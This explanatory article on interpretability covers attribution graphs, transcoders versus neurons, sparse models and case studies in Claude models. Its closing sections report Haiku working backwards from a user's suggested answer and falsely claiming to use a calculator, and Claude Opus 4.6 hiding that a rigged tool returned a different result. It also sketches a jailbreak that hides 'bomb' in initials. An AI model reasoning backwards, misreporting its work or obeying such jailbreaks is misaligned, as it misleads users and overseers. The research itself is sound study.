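The averages cover a large sample of text. Suppose the target has an activation of 1 on ten tokens, and the source has an activation of 4 on five of those ten. The fraction is (5 × 4 × 1)/10 = 2, so a virtual weight of 0.3 gives a score of 0.6. A source with a virtual weight of 0.9 that is never active alongside the target gets a score of 0. For the feature that promotes games, this ranking removed many of the unrelated connections.

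TWERA can also give a high score to a connection with a tiny virtual weight if the two features are often active together. The ranking then reflects the statistics of the text more than the model's weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) similarly objects that the scores depend on which dataset researchers use.

TWERA can also miss inhibition, and is more likely to do so the more reliably one feature suppresses another. If a feature always stops another from activating, the two are never active together, so their connection scores 0 however important it is.

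### Interference in a one-layer transformer

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic measured interference weights directly in a trained language model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Transcoder errors can't explain the weight, because it connects two tokens directly.

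Turner and colleagues scored weights in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the model's average loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to a token with probability $p$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[ s^2\, p(1-p) \right]$$

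A large weight can be ineffective if its token is never plausible. With $s = 1$, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.0002, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.105. The weight to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a weight's size was a poor guide to its function. For some features, however, such as one for Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of both kinds.

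Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss, originally 3.38, by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Yet nearly half of the weights in a random sample had positive average helpfulness. The researchers estimated that preserving even 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

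This result weakens the hope that removing interference would leave a small, readable circuit. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better scoring method would make little difference. They think that describing the same computation with fewer connections requires a different set of units, such as ones that group tokens by language or part of speech.

### Features that are too specific

Even with perfect weights, a general rule needs features that apply across many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested twelve "during" prompts and found no such feature. This is an example of feature splitting, in which a transcoder divides one concept among many narrow features. A rule about when Haiku outputs "during" would have to cover many features, with different ones active on different prompts.

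A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature labelled "US cities", for example, might respond to every US city except New York and Los Angeles. Someone who relied on that label would wrongly conclude that the model had not recognised New York as a US city.

Supernodes hide these differences on a single prompt, but researchers choose them by hand for each graph, which makes it hard to check whether the same mechanism operates on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is probably a hierarchy in which general and specific features coexist, and point to "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders as one attempt to build it.

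## Graphs built from neurons, and models trained to be sparse

Error nodes, split features and skipped steps all arise because researchers describe the model through a second network trained to imitate it. They could avoid these problems by building graphs from the model's own neurons, if those turn out to be interpretable, or by training a model simple enough to interpret directly.

### The case for learned features

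In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than neurons with weak activations set to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test on Gemma 3 4B and got a normalised reconstruction error above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output.

Ratings of individual neurons looked just as bad. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic researchers scored the interpretability of neurons from a one-layer model in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

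However, the thresholding test discards weakly active neurons without checking whether they affect the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that Ameisen and colleagues didn't report the simplest comparison, running the same tracing method on neurons instead of the transcoder.

Shabalin and Piotrowski easily repaired part of the bad result by training one linear map to correct the pruned layer's output. The model's predictions then came closer to the original's than they did with transcoders. Reconstruction was still much worse, so some of what transcoders reconstruct probably has little effect on the model's output. But the linear map is itself a trained component, so this isn't quite a test of neurons alone.

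### Tracing a circuit through neurons

Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, built circuits from the activations of MLP neurons before the output matrix mixes them together. Previous comparisons had used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector, after this mixing. The change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers suggest that this is because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the model to align its computations with single neurons.

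They also changed how they assign credit. In the Llama models they studied, a neuron's activation is a product:

$$a_i = g_i \cdot \operatorname{sigmoid}(g_i) \cdot u_i$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two different weighted sums of the residual stream. Their method, RelP, treats the sigmoid as a constant, along with the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. Suppose $g_i$ is 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and $u_i$ is 3, so the activation is 5.28. Multiplying each sum by its gradient credits 5.28 to $g_i$ and another 5.28 to $u_i$, twice the total. RelP halves both, and the credits add up correctly. It needs one backward pass, whereas the averaged-gradient method they compared it with used ten.

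The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb when the researchers fixed every other neuron at its average. Fixing the circuit's neurons at their averages instead removed almost all of that preference. Neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder features at the same circuit size, but the researchers didn't compare neurons with transcoders.

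A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. Keeping just over 80% of the preference took about 100,000 edges, far more than anyone could read.

Arora and colleagues then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the model. The method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups resembled the supernodes that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. Every intervention changed the top answer except the one on the "state" group.

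For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. This is strong evidence that one neuron can have a consistent role. The agreement between the six groups and Haiku's supernodes is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which groups to expect. Some neurons also fit their groups loosely. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un".

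A graph of neurons has no transcoder error, but its edges generalise less well across prompts. The virtual weight between two transcoder features is the same on every prompt, whereas the effect of a source on a target in a neuron graph also depends on the target's values of $g_i$ and $u_i$, which change with the prompt.

### Whether superposition was a misreading

The original evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, where a car signal seemed to be spread across neurons that mostly detected dogs. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that no later neuron uses the combined signal, though one should if the network had stored "car" there for later use.

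Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were interpretable, compared with almost none of the original's. Neurons in smaller versions were still interpretable but covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular types of car. Superposition would instead predict that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

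Cammarata attributes most language model neurons that seem to have several meanings to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's new role extends an earlier one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron's positive and negative activations, called its poles, write opposite vectors. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

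These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A reader who sees only the inputs "iy" and "do it yourself" might reasonably count two jobs. The InceptionV1 results are harder to dismiss as a matter of definition, but they concern an image classifier rather than a generative model.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron's role by its connections, tracing which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output. They call the result a subcircuit and cluster each neuron's subcircuits from different contexts into modes. For example, one neuron mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

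Their model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

The group also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

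- **Prediction.** A judge model used a description to tell passages where the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** Activations predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- **Writing new text.** Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison, because even a vague label such as "place names" would rule out most of it. The simulation test is more demanding, because the predicted activations have to replace the neuron's real ones in the model. However, it covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found account for most of a neuron's influence.

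### Replies to Goodfire

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether the sparsity result holds in other models. The study covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models.

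Goodfire had left one expert untouched because it is active on every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the same model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. Each expert processes only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons have fewer kinds of token to respond to. Sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model.

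The 286,000 neurons include everything the model needs to predict ordinary text, while a graph includes only what matters for one output, so individual circuits could still be small. But with a count that high, a complete description of a large model seems far off, even if every neuron has a clear label.

Some of the disagreement is about whether to interpret a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by what it writes to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model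 get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. She does not expect it in the MLP neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, the neurons' connections would still be hard to read after the neurons were labelled, because of interference weights like those in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

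### What transcoders add

Many transcoder features in later layers are close copies of single neurons, so the two kinds of graph often contain the same units. In open transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found features that matched the 28 addition neurons Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing those features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Training larger transcoders added few reproducible features. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained with different random seeds, had only about 22,000 features in common. That is close to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

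Transcoders did better than neurons on rare, specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that the best transcoder feature for a phrase was active on it in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. On a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons with several meanings each, while the transcoder combined neurons into clean "red" features. The researchers aren't sure to what extent the original model itself represents such features.

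Gemma Scope transcoders also gave higher replacement scores than neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token, but TopK transcoders did not. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations but noticeably less interpretable across their full activation range. A neuron graph is therefore easiest to read when strongly active neurons in later layers account for most of the effect.

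### Transformers with few weights

Researchers can also change the model itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

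They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one, fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. An edge in these circuits is a single non-zero weight. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

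1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the last position, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts.

This circuit explains both where the head attends and what it copies, without a separate analysis of the attention pattern. It also applies to the whole task rather than to one prompt.

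Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would wrongly close long nested lists with one bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a related method.

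Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they examined in detail for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. They found that removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. However, a later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that the extracted circuits may not match the model's actual computations. The weights are exact, but fixing the rest of the model's activations at their averages is still an intervention, and Gao and colleagues accept that it is an imperfect test.

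Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the approach to produce frontier models.

Researchers have tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by training maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

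### Sparse attention through further training

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* starts from a finished model and removes only attention connections. Each pair of positions gets a gate that is either open or closed, and the probability that it opens depends on the query and key:

$$P(\text{gate}_{ij} = 1) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

A closed gate blocks all copying between the two positions. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a chosen limit.

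| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after training | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, and OLMo largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks. Circuits found by activation patching used up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges.

This is a small drawback compared with that of weight-sparse training, but the MLP layers are still as hard to read, so attribution graphs still need transcoders or neurons. Further training may also have changed how the model does a task, even though the losses are similar. In the paper's small demonstration on addition, training with the sparsity penalty led to a much simpler method than ordinary training did.

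### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | Exact | Approximate or uncertain | Scale and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder graph | The output on one prompt, and the edges within the substitute model | Whether the substitute takes the original's steps | Open transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters; expensive to train |
| Neuron graph | The neurons and their activations | Credit passed through each neuron's non-linear function | No training, but larger models use more neurons per token |
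| Weight-sparse transformer | Every weight in the circuit | The effect of fixing the rest of the model at its average | Tens of millions of non-zero weights; 100–1,000 times the compute |
| Sparse attention | Which attention connections are open | Whether the retrained model works like the original | Tested up to 7 billion parameters; slightly higher loss |

For a model already in use, researchers can check a transcoder graph against a neuron graph, which requires no transcoder training. Like a per-layer transcoder graph, the neuron graph may reveal an intermediate step that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph skips.

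## What the graphs show about recall, planning and declining to answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published on Claude 3.5 Haiku come from that quarter, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases can therefore show that Haiku used a particular mechanism on a particular prompt, but not how often it uses that mechanism.

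Publishing only successes also creates a risk that some explanations look neat by luck. The researchers reduced this risk by fixing their feature labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions. However, they didn't register their hypotheses in advance, and ran the interventions only on cases they had already picked as interesting.

### Recall in two steps

The graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has two branches that meet near the output. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both branches then activate "say Austin" features and also raise the "Austin" logit directly. The "Dallas" features also have direct positive edges to "Austin" features, without going through "Texas".

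Interventions in Haiku itself are consistent with this account. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

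Lindsey and colleagues then tested the intermediate step by swapping one state for another. They computed a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", took the "California" features from it, and injected them into the Dallas run while suppressing "Texas". Haiku answered "Sacramento". "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the shortcut still promoted "Austin", but the route through the state outweighed it, at least with an injection of this strength. Swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but some needed stronger injections, which they suggest is because these features fit less naturally into the circuit.

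None of these interventions isolates the shortcut. Suppressing "Dallas" weakens both routes, so the experiments don't show how much the shortcut contributes to the answer.

Someone who saw only the outputs would know that Haiku gave the right answer, but not which route it took. They could ask about many other cities, and success with obscure ones would be evidence that the model wasn't reciting memorised sentences. But they would probably settle on one explanation, with no reason to suspect that the model used both routes on the same prompt.

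The account above also simplifies the graph. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this question. Another feature, in a late layer, lowers the logit of "Austin" exactly where "Austin" is likely to come next. Lindsey and colleagues found similar features in other graphs and suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence.

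*The Circuits Research Landscape* compares an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program, so the graph doesn't directly show how the model stores facts in general. The mechanism for answering two-step questions doesn't seem unique to Haiku, though. Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuits look similar in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word. Features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would then combine to produce "rabbit".

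The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break between the two lines. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for the rhyming sound. At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, these activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features there have positive edges to "say rabbit" features just before the final word.

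To check where these features matter, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. The intervention changed the probability of the final word only at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere, but the injected "green" feature had no effect at other positions even though it could have.

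To test whether the word chosen in advance influences the rest of the line, the researchers computed another graph for the word "like" in the middle of it. The same "rabbit" features were active, and they promoted features for comparisons, which lead to phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit".

The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time, usually writing a new line to fit it. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes. In one published example, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", which suggests that the injected features represent the animal as well as the word.

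An observer who saw only the second line would have had little reason to suspect planning, because a model that improvised could have written it too. Even with graphs, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may have improvised.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later studied the same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, a newer Anthropic model, without using transcoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it to mention a mouse, a house and cheese, converted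 both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's residual stream at the line break. About half the time, the model replaced "rabbit", most often with "mouse" or "house".

This is independent evidence that the line break carries information about the coming rhyme. It is weaker evidence of a coherent plan, because some of the new lines were odd. One ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

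### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen wanted a definition of planning strict enough to test in other models. They say that a model engages in latent planning, meaning planning that it doesn't write out, if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later.
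2. **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

Finding a later word in the model's activations with a probe satisfies neither condition. Some cases satisfy the first condition but not the second. For example, when a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", it may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin". But the model could predict "is" without knowing the capital, so the representation probably didn't affect its choice of "is".

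The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders. In the simplest tasks, a small word had to agree with a later one. For example, a model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Another task described animals leaving a group, and the model had to choose "is" if one remained and "are" otherwise.

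All the models did well when the right word was the more common "a" or "are", so the informative cases are those that needed "an" or "is":

| Parameters | When "an" was right | When "is" was right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always chose "a" | Mostly chose "are" |
| 4 billion | Sometimes chose "an" | Chose "is" slightly less than half the time |
| 8 billion | Chose "an" more often than the 4-billion model | Always chose "is" |
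| 14 billion | Chose "an" more than 80% of the time | Always chose "is" |

The small models produced the right number even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", so they didn't fail because of an inability to subtract.

In the graph for the accountant example, "accountant" features in the 14-billion-parameter model activate features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" when "an" was correct. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had little effect.

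An "accountant" feature might also raise the logit of "an" directly, because the two often occur together. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all the later features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features such as "say an".

One possible objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that choosing "an" is just starting the word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1 dog left" is much less plausible as a single unit. This weakens the objection, although both tasks involve looking ahead by only a token or two.

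Hanna and Ameisen call the planning circuits in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models "nascent". Strengthening the planning features made these models choose "an" too, so the features were already connected to the choice of article. When the models failed, they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded. Someone who saw only their mistakes might conclude that they don't plan.

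The method worked less well in Spanish. When the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, even the largest chose "la" correctly less than 60% of the time. Few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. The results were better for Chinese measure words, which depend on the noun that follows, as "loaf" depends on "bread". In a test of only ten sentences, replacing the planning features with those from another sentence made the model produce the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

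Couplets require planning further ahead, and the Qwen-3 models used a different method from Haiku's. They wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect when a line of poetry is about to end caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyming sound.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the two conditions by suppressing the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and injecting features for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of up to 60%. This is evidence of forward planning.

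To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines, then had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have made that rhyme more likely than the original line did. The model completed both lines with the new rhyme about equally often.

The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. A few graphs for the largest model contained a "say night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers steered models with such features during children's stories, larger models were more likely to prepare for the feature's word, for example by writing "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only 10% of the continuations contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

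Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about small models. They studied 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, partly because the evidence from Haiku consists of a few examples in a model that outsiders can't inspect. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference to steer the model, rather than training transcoders. In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

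Their test of backward planning uses only the text the model writes. They took a second line the model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and deleted its last word and the whole first line. The model then had to finish the line without knowing what it should rhyme with. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had helped to prepare for it. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models chose that rhyme about as reliably.

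So a careful observer of outputs could have found evidence that the models write towards a rhyme, but couldn't have learned where the models represent it. The location also varies between models. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, while steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models.

The two studies may disagree about couplets because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen identified rhyme features using a rule that they say misses many of them, whereas an average difference in activations can include information that no single feature captures. Hanna and Ameisen also kept steering the model while it completed the line, which may have hidden the effect of the line itself. In the test by Maar and colleagues, a model could beat chance by preparing only the last few words, as in "in the night", so their result doesn't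 show that small models plan a whole line around its last word.

Maar and colleagues also traced how Gemma 2 9B uses the rhyme. In four couplets, they ran the model without steering but gave two attention heads the activations those heads had under steering. This reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word. The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect word choice mainly near the end of the second line.

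### Declining to answer about unknown people

Michael Batkin is an invented person. When a user asks "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?", Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A reader might naturally guess from the first reply that the model declines because it searches its memory for Batkin and finds nothing.

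The graph suggests that declining is closer to the default. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promotes the apology. Features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them, also activate this group. Features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but they influence the first word of the reply less than the "can't answer" group does.

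Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about Michael Jordan to see how the model comes to give an answer. Features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities and shown that these features affect whether a model answers. The graphs add an account of what activates such features and how they influence the reply.

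Interventions supported the main parts of this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing those features on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The graph suggests that activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question should push the model towards declining, but doing so wasn't enough to make it decline. Many of the interventions also had to be unusually strong, another sign that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

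The same circuit helps explain a mistake Haiku made. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. But it replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active on the Karpathy question, and none of the "known answer" features were active on the Batson question. Suppressing them strongly on the Karpathy question eventually made the model decline to answer, and activating them on the Batson question made it invent an answer.

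The experiments suggest that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, which weakened its default to decline, and then guessed a plausible title, although the reply alone could be mistaken for a false belief about who wrote the paper. If the experiments are right, the features labelled "known answer" may partly track whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model knows the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether this circuit reflects any deeper knowledge of what the model knows.

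### Features that stay inactive

The Jordan question also exposes a gap in attribution graphs. Part of the reason the model answers is that the "can't answer" features are suppressed, but a graph includes only features that are active. With made-up numbers, the input to one "can't answer" feature might look like this:

| Source of input | Batkin question | Jordan question |
|---|---|---|
| Features for the chat format | 2.0 | 2.0 |
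| "Unknown name" features | 1.0 | 0 |
| "Known entity" and "known answer" features | 0 | −2.5 |
| Total input | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Activation, with a threshold of 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 |

On the Jordan question, the feature's activation is zero, so the ordinary graph has no node for it. The edge with a weight of −2.5 is also missing, because it has no target. The graph would show paths from "Michael Jordan" and "sport" to "Basketball", but not that the "known answer" features had prevented the model from declining to answer.

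Researchers can recover the missing part by comparing two prompts. They can identify the "can't answer" features in the Batkin graph, then add them as targets when computing the Jordan graph. This is possible because an inactive feature still receives input. Lindsey and colleagues found the inhibition this way.

Researchers have to guess which second prompt will reveal the suppressed features, whereas one of the main attractions of attribution graphs is that people can explore them without a hypothesis. Haiku's transcoder has far too many inactive features to add them all to the graph. Researchers could instead remove the active features one at a time and see which inactive ones switch on, but this would miss a feature that several others suppress at once.

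A similar problem arose with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, and Haiku began to comply before refusing in its second sentence. The graphs for its first few words showed mostly copying and grammar, and couldn't show why the features for refusing had stayed inactive.

The researchers compared these graphs with those for a direct request, which the model refused at once. The comparison suggested that Haiku had represented the bomb and the request for instructions without connecting them. They then activated a feature for "make a bomb" right after the model had spelled out the word, at ten times the level it reached later in the reply. The model could now refuse immediately. Activating features that respond to bombs in general had much less effect.

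### Reasoning that works backwards from an answer

Haiku had already finished adding 36 and 59 when it gave a wrong account of how it did so. Lindsey and colleagues also studied reasoning that Haiku wrote before giving an answer. In one problem, it had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

Haiku wrote out its steps and gave 0.8 as the cosine. It can't compute this cosine directly, and the graph shows no sign of an attempt. Instead, the model divided the user's suggested answer, 4, by 5, so that multiplying by 5 in a later step would give 4. In the graph, features for the user's "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 feed into features for dividing by 5, which lead to "8" as the next digit.

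Suppressing any group of features in this path weakened the groups after it. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model's reply away from 0.8. These results support the claim that the user's suggestion determined the supposed calculation.

The researchers compared this with two other problems. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When it needed cos(23423) without a suggested answer, its written answer described using a calculator, although it had none. That graph showed what looked like a guess and no real calculation, though the researchers couldn't rule out a calculation that the transcoder had missed.

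Someone who read only the reply to the first problem would probably conclude that Haiku had calculated the cosine and happened to agree with the user. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so a reader with a calculator could spot an error, but couldn't tell from the error alone whether the model had guessed badly or worked backwards.

When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggestion, Haiku's steps consistently led to whichever answer the user had suggested. In the square root problem, it always found that the square root of 64 was 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. An observer could run this test without a graph and learn that the suggestion mattered, but the graph also shows how it mattered by identifying the division by 5.

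The graph doesn't show why Haiku used the suggestion. That depends on why its attention heads attended to the "4", which the graph can't show because the researchers had frozen the attention patterns. They also chose an artificial problem and had a clear idea of what they would find. Detecting such reasoning in ordinary use, without already suspecting it, would be harder.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found a related mismatch in Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

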